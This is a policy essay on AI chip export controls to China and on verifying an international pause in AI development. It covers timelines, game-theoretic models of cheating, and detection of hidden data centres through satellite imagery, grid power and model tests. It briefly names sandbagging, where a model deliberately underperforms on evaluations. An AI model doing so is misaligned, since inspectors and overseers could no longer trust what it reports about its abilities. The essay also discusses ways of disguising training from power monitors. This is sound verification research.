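Chan nonetheless thinks American policy made a big difference. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the Biden administration added more controls in 2022 and 2023. Chan says these measures alarmed Chinese leaders enough that they made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

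The clearest change is that Chinese companies now buy more Chinese chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan, but about 55% in 2025, when Chinese suppliers had 41%. Chinese AI developers now work with Huawei and Cambricon to make their software run well on Chinese chips. In March 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Without controls, the state would still have paid for new fabs, but private companies would have had little reason to buy slower chips with less familiar software.

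Market share exaggerates the effect, though. Suppose foreign companies sell 900,000 chips in a country and domestic companies sell 100,000. If controls cut foreign sales to 150,000, the domestic share rises from 10% to 40% even if domestic sales stay the same. Chinese chipmakers would probably have grown quickly under any policy, because demand for AI chips has soared everywhere since ChatGPT came out, the month after the controls.

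Chinese chipmakers also can't quickly turn new orders into more chips. Chan considers advanced chipmaking capacity China's main near-term bottleneck, and Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce too. While these limits last, extra demand mostly raises prices and investment, and production increases later. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's chips, as the smuggling trade shows.

ChinaTalk predicted in 2022 that Chinese firms wouldn't be able to make 7-nanometre chips at scale without American technology for perhaps a decade or more. SMIC now makes the dies for about a million Huawei AI chips a year. But SMIC still relies on foreign machines, so its output doesn't show that the prediction was wrong.

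### Comparing firms before and after controls

An older American rule offers a better test, because it came with a natural comparison group. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft had listed 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the 18 others. They followed both groups until 2013:

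| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

The last row covers Chinese firms that made similar goods and sold to the affected importers. Their increase is smaller than it looks, because these suppliers had filed only about 0.02 related applications each per year. The rise comes to roughly 90 extra applications a year among 1,321 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so some may have entered the business because of the controls.

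The main result for importers is more robust, although the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely. Private firms accounted for most of the response, which suggests that controls can affect companies that state plans alone do not. But patents do not necessarily lead to products, and the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity.

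Studies of the Entity List, a US register of foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to, are less consistent. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not, and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing cut revenue by 58% and staff by 33%, but didn't make the surviving firms noticeably less solvent. They did not study innovation, but they cite several papers that, unlike Cao and colleagues, found that it increased after listing.

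Part of the disagreement may come from the type of control. The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, so firms had a definite gap to fill. The Entity List can cut a firm off from nearly all American technology and from its research partners. Still, Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, which fits the 2007 result for suppliers. In the chip industry, the comparable suppliers are China's makers of tools and memory.

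Huawei, added to the list in 2019, is the best-known success. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), it came back arguably stronger by developing its own technology and moving into new products. But few listed firms have Huawei's size or government backing. The American government added 264 Chinese companies to the list in 2024, compared with about 10 a year from 2014 to 2018, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Most of them are probably more like the firms in the two studies than like Huawei.

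### What happened to the H20?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. The chip was much slower than an H100 at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it useful for inference. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying it.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. In May, US senators introduced the Chip Security Act. In mid-July the administration promised to allow H20 sales again by granting licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted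 to American technology.

On 31 July China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote control. In August officials again urged companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

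Industrial policy probably explains more of this than security features do. Regulators had discouraged H20 purchases eight months before the Chip Security Act existed. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had also told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, a rule that excluded every foreign supplier regardless of its security features. The government let in some H200s in August 2026, which would be odd if it believed that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors.

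Other causes are hard to rule out. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended Chinese leaders and helped turn them against the chip. Buyers had also learned from the ban and its sudden reversal that their supply could stop at any time. The security concern may have been sincere, since a government has good reason to fear an off-switch in chips that its companies will depend on for years. The American tracking proposals gave the regulator a public argument and may have hastened the summons, but sales would probably have suffered even without them.

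### Can controls be too strict?

Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a game-theoretic model of export controls, in which each side chooses its best response to the other's choices. According to Ansari's summary of the results, controls that are too strict can speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too lax let smuggling and other evasion continue. The most effective controls are in between, with carefully targeted enforcement and compliance costs that the regulated companies can bear.

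A made-up example, separate from their model, shows how a strict ban could backfire. A country makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year and imports another 2 million. If imports continue, its own output grows 1.5× a year. If a ban stops them, the extra orders raise that growth to 1.8×. The country then gets this much new compute, in H100-equivalents:

| Year | Imports continue | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|
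| 1 | 3.5 million | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 4.3 million | 3.2 million |
| 3 | 5.4 million | 5.8 million |
| 4 | 7.1 million | 10.5 million |

In the model, the ban reduces the country's new compute for two years, after which the country adds more each year than it would have without the ban. If growth rises only to 1.6×, that increase doesn't come until the fifth year, and if a shortage of tools keeps growth at 1.5×, it never comes. Nobody has measured how much the controls have changed the growth of Chinese AI chip production, so the model can't show whether current policy is too strict.

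A leaky ban causes a different problem by leaving chips without reliable import records. If smugglers brought in 1.5 million of the 2 million banned chips, the country would lose little compute, but about half of its new chips in the first year would lack such records.

### Chips, tools and security features

Controls on chips are the measure most likely to help Chinese chipmakers, because they create demand for Chinese substitutes without making those substitutes harder to produce. Some American officials hope that selling chips to China would hold back Chinese chipmakers by keeping Chinese developers using American software. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that these officials misunderstand how AI works. The Chinese government's import limits are another obstacle. Lifting the controls now would probably slow Huawei less than never imposing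 them would have.

Controls on chipmaking tools limit production directly, but only if other countries join in. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, compared monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products to China from 2017 to August 2024. The American controls of 2020–2023 reduced US chip exports to China by 21%. They had no clear effect on US tool exports to China, while other countries' rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese buyers were preparing for tighter restrictions. Advance warning of further controls may therefore have helped China equip its fabs sooner.

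KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a Korean study, seems to conflict with this result. It reports that China's imports of chipmaking tools fell by 32.5% after October 2022, although Dutch exports rose. The fall was largest in regions with advanced fabs, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. China still can't buy EUV machines in either case, but the two findings could both be right if Chinese companies bought more tools for older processes while foreign-owned fabs bought fewer.

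Tool controls also create customers for Chinese toolmakers, just as chip controls do for Huawei. SMIC has begun to test the first Chinese immersion DUV machine, a type it has so far had to import. But learning to make lithography machines takes much longer than learning to design chips, so on balance tool controls probably delay an independent Chinese supply of advanced chips.

Required security features don't reduce the supply of chips, so they affect Chinese industry mainly by changing how much buyers trust the chips. Ansari expects importing countries to resist remote off-switches in particular, because these would give the few chip-producing states power over everyone else's infrastructure. Location reports should be easier to accept. They could even reduce the pressure on China to build its own chips if the American government allowed sales in return that it would otherwise ban. They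 would make little difference in China if they were added to a ban, because few of the chips would legally arrive there.

Countries outside America's closest circle of allies may offer a clearer test than China, because many of them have no AI chip industry to protect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that these countries would resent depending on American goodwill for chips, and that some might look for an alternative to both superpowers. Nvidia is about to make its monitoring software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. If cloud companies in these countries then start switching to Huawei, distrust of the software will be a more likely reason than industrial policy. If they don't switch, that will be weaker evidence, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

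## Would verification be ready before the AI systems it is meant to govern?

Some verification tools would probably be ready, but hardware that can withstand tampering by a state probably would not. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By then, governments could have chip registers, inspectors, location software and perhaps an early retrofit. If the dangerous systems arrive in the early 2030s instead, work that starts now could make a much bigger difference. Inspectors would also need to detect cheating quickly, because AI that does AI research could go from roughly human-level to far stronger within a year or two.

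### Three durations

The case for starting now depends on how long verification takes to prepare, when dangerous systems arrive, and when compute-based verification stops working.

Preparation time depends on the tool. Registers and location software would take about a year. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander allows one to two years for data-centre monitoring equipment, while Harack and colleagues thought verifying rules on data-centre computing would take five years of serious work. One to two years seems achievable for a first version, but five is more realistic for a system that a state can't defeat, since today's pilots cover only a few servers. Tamper-evident chips would not be widespread until 2032–2034.

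Compute-based verification could become less effective for several reasons. Ansari expects chipmaking to become too dispersed for it between 2032 and 2036. The compute needed to build a dangerous system will also fall, but it probably starts high, because the first such system is likely to need about as much compute as the largest training run of its day. If the largest run takes 10²⁷ FLOP now and grows 5× a year, a first dangerous system at the end of 2028 would take 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 7 million H100s running for 100 days. If software then became 3× more efficient each year, 10,000 H100s could do the same job by the end of 2034, or by late 2031 at 10× a year. Inspectors would therefore have three to six years in which a secret project still needed a large site.

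The table shows how the order of events affects the value of preparation. The dates are only examples.

| Order of events | Example | What work begun now achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems arrive, all tools are ready, verification fades | 2028, 2032, 2034 | Only the quickest tools are ready in time |
| All tools are ready, dangerous systems arrive, verification fades | 2031, 2033, 2037 | Inspectors have every tool while hiding is still hard |
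| All tools are ready, verification fades, dangerous systems arrive | 2032, 2036, 2042 | The tools lose much of their value before anyone needs them |
| Verification fades before all tools are ready | 2031, 2034 | The slow work comes too late |

Preparation is most valuable if the dangerous systems arrive after the slow tools could be ready but before hiding becomes easy. In the 2033 example, a three-year delay would leave inspectors without the slow tools when the systems arrived. If the systems arrive in 2028, the slow tools can still help later, but only if simpler ones sustain an agreement until then.

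With long timelines, the biggest threats to verification are that the chip industry disperses and that unregistered chips accumulate for years. The minimum compute needed to build a dangerous system is less likely to fall too far before the first one exists, because the leading developers would normally build it first. But that could still happen if an agreement held the leaders back while algorithms improved, or if someone discovered a method that needed little compute from the start.

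### When might the dangerous systems arrive?

Many forecasts use the full automation of AI research as the milestone, because AI could then improve itself without waiting for human researchers. OpenAI's target date for reaching it is 15 months away. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as able to set its own research questions.

OpenAI says it has already reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they worked fewer hours than the humans.

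The number of hours overstates how much AI has sped up research. Agents needed human help in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the priorities, and experiments still need compute. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to speed up less than its usage figures suggest.

According to the Institute for Progress, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median forecast is the end of 2028. On that forecast, a tool that takes two years to build has about an even chance of being ready in time.

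Kokotajlo also now expects an earlier milestone, the automated coder, to arrive sooner. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change.

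The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles roughly every seven months. If AI can do a day's work now, at that rate it could do a month's work in about two and a half years. The evidence on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, is weaker. In one open-ended safety project, though, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

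More cautious estimates put full automation in the 2030s. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, used these trends to make a simple forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. One forecaster on the Plan A team sees a 20% chance that even the automated coder will not exist by January 2035. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup in AI progress, although Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models above the earlier trend. The Institute for Progress adds that full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, for example if developers run short of data or if gains in mathematics do not carry over to work whose results are harder to check.

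The evidence for rapid automation of coding is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date. OpenAI benefits from appearing close to its goal, but it met its last deadline by its own measure. Governments should therefore take 2028 seriously without assuming that verification finished later would be useless.

### How much warning would there be?

Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up AI research and goes from roughly human-level to far stronger. If one side cheats, a faster takeoff gives the other side less time to notice and respond.

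*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that starts with the automated coder and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It sets the takeoff's length at 18 months, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. That group's published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so each forecaster leaves a 10% chance of a takeoff longer than their own figure in that range.

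Progress in the model accelerates because better AI speeds up research and compute keeps growing. By Gan's formula, developers cover about 10% of the distance in the first six months, 20% in the next six and 70% in the last six. The second half of the distance takes only three months. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months barely helps, since the second half still takes about four months.

The warning time therefore depends heavily on where an agreement stops development. If both sides stop at the automated coder, a cheater with a leading developer's compute needs about 18 months to finish the takeoff. If they stop halfway through the takeoff, the cheater needs three months and could start and finish between twice-yearly inspections. An early agreement can work with slower and less reliable verification than a late one.

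The Plan A team draws a similar conclusion. In its scenario, the agreement begins about a year before the automated coder arrives, and the team thinks an earlier start would be even better. It would worry much more about secret projects if the deal began when AI was already doing much of the research.

### Why a pause gets harder to verify

Gan's main result is that a pause becomes less stable over time even if nobody cheats. If two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding compute, a secret project that starts later in the pause has more compute and needs less time to catch up with the leader.

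In the main example, the follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. With a constant speed of own research, the catch-up time is

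T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so in the model the follower's own research speed doubles every year. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

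The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own development within that time. To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each country a score for each outcome:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 for a country whose secret advance succeeds
- 1.0 each if they race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

In the example, a country gets 3.2 points if it cheats undetected, 2.5 if both countries keep to the pause, and 1.0 if they race. A cheater that gets caught ends up in a race, so cheating no longer benefits a country once the chance of getting caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring each month to keep the chance at 32%. But neither will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race. The cost exceeds that gain when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which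 happens 18.9 months into the pause.

Several changes would move that date:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
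| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | It never starts |

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous, so both countries have more to lose by cheating. In the case with cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is the limit of the model rather than a predicted collapse, because after that point too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

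The dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. The scores and the cost of monitoring have no empirical basis. The growth of compute and its effect on research speed are also assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also assumes that the follower's time to respond to cheating by the leader stays fixed at 12 months. If that time shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

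Another assumption is that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it at the paused level. In the main example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

The 32% is also a low standard. It would deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as assumed in the model, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch a cheater with 90% probability at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either would pay for in the example. Governments that care more about security than Gan's scores imply might pay for that much, but others might refuse the agreement.

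The basic mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates. If compute keeps growing during a pause, verification has to get faster or cheaper, or the pause has to end sooner. Negotiators could also limit compute growth, which would slow or stop the closing of the window.

### How far could a secret project get?

In Gan's example, a cheater can use its ordinary research programme, whose compute keeps growing. Plan A is supposed to rule this out by putting inspectors in the declared data centres. A cheater would then have only hidden chips and would struggle to get more.

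The Plan A team expects a secret project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if it had competently diverted chips in advance. The team gives such a project about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top human experts undetected before 2040. The project would also have trouble secretly using the best legal AI systems for its research, because inspectors would monitor what those systems do.

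Gan's formulas are roughly consistent with Alexander's claim that the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. With 30 times less compute, research would be about 5.5 times slower. A project that started at the automated coder with a fixed stock of chips would need about 14 years to finish the takeoff, compared with 18 months for a leading developer whose compute kept growing. But if research speed rose only with the cube root of compute, the project would need less than seven years. Ideas from legal research would shorten both times, and Plan A would require companies to publish their research ideas. The 10% estimate therefore depends on how much a small project can achieve with other people's discoveries.

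The team thinks the agreement itself is much more likely to fail, with about a 50% chance that it dissolves or badly degrades before 2040. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades. Better verification would remove some reasons for a collapse but could not prevent a change of government or a conflict over something else.

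If a deal collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than one that had never stopped. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that the countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute by then. By Gan's formulas, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months would take about eight months with 10 times the compute, and three with 100 times. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Under this plan, each side could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own.

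Plan A would also make the rivals more equal by letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Gan finds that when rivals are equal, nobody has a lead to protect them while they respond. If a secret 12-month advance is decisive, cooperation in the example lasts only until month 12.4, but Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. The plan therefore needs much cheaper or stronger monitoring than Gan assumes, or inspections that actually limit cheaters to a small stock of hidden chips.

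### What do Plan A's critics dispute?

Some critics think Plan A controls the wrong thing. In a discussion of the scenario started by the AI Futures Project, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the spread of AI research, whereas Plan A favors transparency. The team replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also said that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most progress comes from compute, which secret projects can't easily get.

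Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. A company might describe a new training method too vaguely for foreign regulators to recognise its importance, and others would copy it before governments had agreed on a response. Because chips and factories are physical objects, the commenter favoured destroying many of the chips and dismantling the supply chain. If the agreement then failed, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again.

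The team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could slowly pull ahead if everyone else had stopped. The same project would matter little while the rest of the world had vastly more compute and better AI. The commenter replied that spies would probably expose the project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. Neither side had much evidence on chip failures, but the disagreement shows that a shutdown makes a collapse less dangerous and a successful secret project more dangerous.

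The political objections are harder to answer with better monitoring, which can show whether each side has kept its promises but can't make those promises acceptable. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

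*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not expect to fall behind and so may see no need for an agreement. It also warns that monitoring equipment would give governments access to much of what people and businesses do with AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that the side that is behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that the alternatives, apart from a full shutdown, would make surveillance worse.

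The same critique points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. Radar can show a missile launch, but experts might disagree about evidence of forbidden AI research. The author replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one. In Gan's example, though, even a two-month delay before the leader restarts brings the end of cooperation forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the governments spent two months arguing over the evidence, they would lose as much time as if their engineers had needed two months to restart.

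## Can evidence from power, buildings and models replace evidence from chips?

Evidence from power, buildings and models can support chip records but probably can't replace them. Satellite images and electricity data can reveal a large data centre no matter who made its chips, so they would still work if chipmaking spread to many countries. But they become unreliable once a dangerous system needs only a site with a few thousand H100-equivalents. Tests of AI models and tips from insiders depend less on the size of the site, but a state can hide a model from testers, and nobody knows how often insiders would speak up.

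### What do satellite images show?

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a permit or a company announcement, then searches satellite images of the area for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. It estimates the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans, and this estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. It then uses the power estimate to estimate how many chips are inside.

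By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval 30% to 79%), about three times the share reported in July. The 99 sites in its November list range from under 50 to 1,246 megawatts, and the record for the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But these sites are easier to find than others, because most of their owners file permits or announce their plans. Epoch AI warns that it misses many sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute.

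For the smallest site that satellites can reliably reveal, *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. Clymer's classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, which is roughly the size needed for 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think cooling equipment explains the difference:

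| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

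The evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts is weak, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The largest site that Clymer's classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the results don't show how well it detects sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The test also included only four small sites, and a classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites than Clymer's classifier can.

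Even if the limit stays at 10 megawatts, the amount of compute that fits under it will grow. The largest site in Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,200 per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site with the same chips would hold about 12,000. If chips' performance per watt keeps growing 30% a year, it could hold 26,000 after three years.

### What if the owner hides the site?

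The 10-megawatt limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Some data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

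Construction is a more promising time to look for a hidden data center than operation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that satellites would be much more likely to reveal the building and maintenance work than the running site. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to choose a site on land, either underground or disguised as ordinary industry.

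Inspectors can also study old satellite images. Epoch AI uses dated images to work out when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs, and the archives keep growing whether or not governments prepare for an agreement. Someone studying these images in 2030 could therefore still detect construction that a state began in 2026. This makes satellite evidence less urgent to prepare than a chip register, which can't recover sales records that a company has already lost.

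Inspectors would still need to visit industrial sites that could be disguised data centres. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors might go to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. This is feasible because smelters are few and their power lines are visible from space, but visiting every building that uses one megawatt would be much harder.

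### How small a site can electricity records reveal?

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that only a few hundred to about 1,300 data centres in the world were that large. But inspectors would also have to check smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, including at least 137 mines in the United States alone. At 0.1 megawatts, the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other American businesses use a similar amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that the size of a load that small is not enough to identify a data centre.

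In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) is more optimistic, at least about countries whose electricity data the inspectors can trust. The paper considers a secret project that splits its training between sites with 16 H100s each, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. With cooling, each site draws about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households.

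If such a site has its own meter, it is fairly easy to spot because its power use is nearly constant. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Most businesses have a load factor of about 0.5. Of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. Power companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared what it sent down each line with what its meters recorded, and cut the theft by over 80%.

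The harder case is a site behind the meter of a much larger customer. About 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much power as 16 H100s do, and could therefore mask them. Parshall's solution is random inspections. If the project uses k of the N possible sites and inspectors visit n of them, the chance that they miss every one is about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

The project has up to two years to finish, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one of its sites in that time:

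| Training run | Hidden sites | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. If the project can hide small clusters inside much larger sites, the figure for 10²⁶ FLOP rises to about 6,700.

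Splitting a run into tiny sites therefore helps a cheater less than it seems, because every extra site is another chance to get caught. Needing less compute does help. If software improves 3× a year, the number of sites needed falls tenfold about every two years, and the number of inspections needed rises nearly as much. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, two sites would be enough, and by the same formula inspectors would need about 91,000 visits a year.

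The method also works better against companies than against governments. Parshall assumes that the meter readings are genuine and leaves out power generated off the grid. A government looking for illegal projects at home can rely on its own power companies, but a government hiding its own project could falsify their records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers it possible for a state to secretly generate the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need. Scher and colleagues do see one political advantage in electricity data, which are less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier for rivals to share.

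Once inspectors know about a site, a power meter can also give some idea of what the chips are doing. During training, the chips alternate between heavy computation and exchanging data, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that searches for this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, and wrongly flagged 1% of cases in which the site was only serving users. The best disguise tested hid 13% of runs for a whole day, but in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with it took roughly two to four times as much compute. All the power data came from simulations, so the program still needs a trial at a real data centre.

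### What can inspectors learn from the models themselves?

Evaluations, which test what a model can do, can prove that a model has a forbidden ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, but can't easily prove that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Harack and colleagues also list the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

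Inspectors can learn similar things by watching how deployed systems behave, and they don't need the owner's permission to do this with a public chatbot. A state might keep a secret system off the market but still reveal it by using it, for example in a wave of unusually skilful cyberattacks. That evidence could come too late to stop the state from building the system, and inspectors would struggle to rule out that talented people were behind the attacks.

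*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests evaluating the models of known developers for gains in ability that their declared work doesn't explain. Suppose a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its model matches earlier models that took 10²⁶ FLOP. The company may have hidden most of its training, or it may just have better software. If software efficiency improves 3× a year, two years of ordinary progress would account for nearly the whole difference. A surprising test result is therefore a reason to ask for the company's training records, but not proof of a violation.

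Training records are much more informative about declared models. They describe the data, code and compute used, and inspectors can repeat parts of the training to check that the records are genuine. But a developer can secretly train a second model without leaving any record that inspectors would see, and the first model's records would still be accurate.

Provenance tests show whether one model derives from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. A developer can add a watermark, a hidden signal that a tester can later trigger, or a tester can look for a fingerprint, a pattern the model already has. If an agreement allowed only approved models, such tests could show that a company was offering an altered copy of one.

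Some fingerprints even survive distillation. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested this with sets of 1,000 training examples, a varying share of which were maths problems that carried the fingerprint:

| Maths problems among the 1,000 examples | Fingerprint found in 100 test answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 200 | 82 |
| 800 | 93 |

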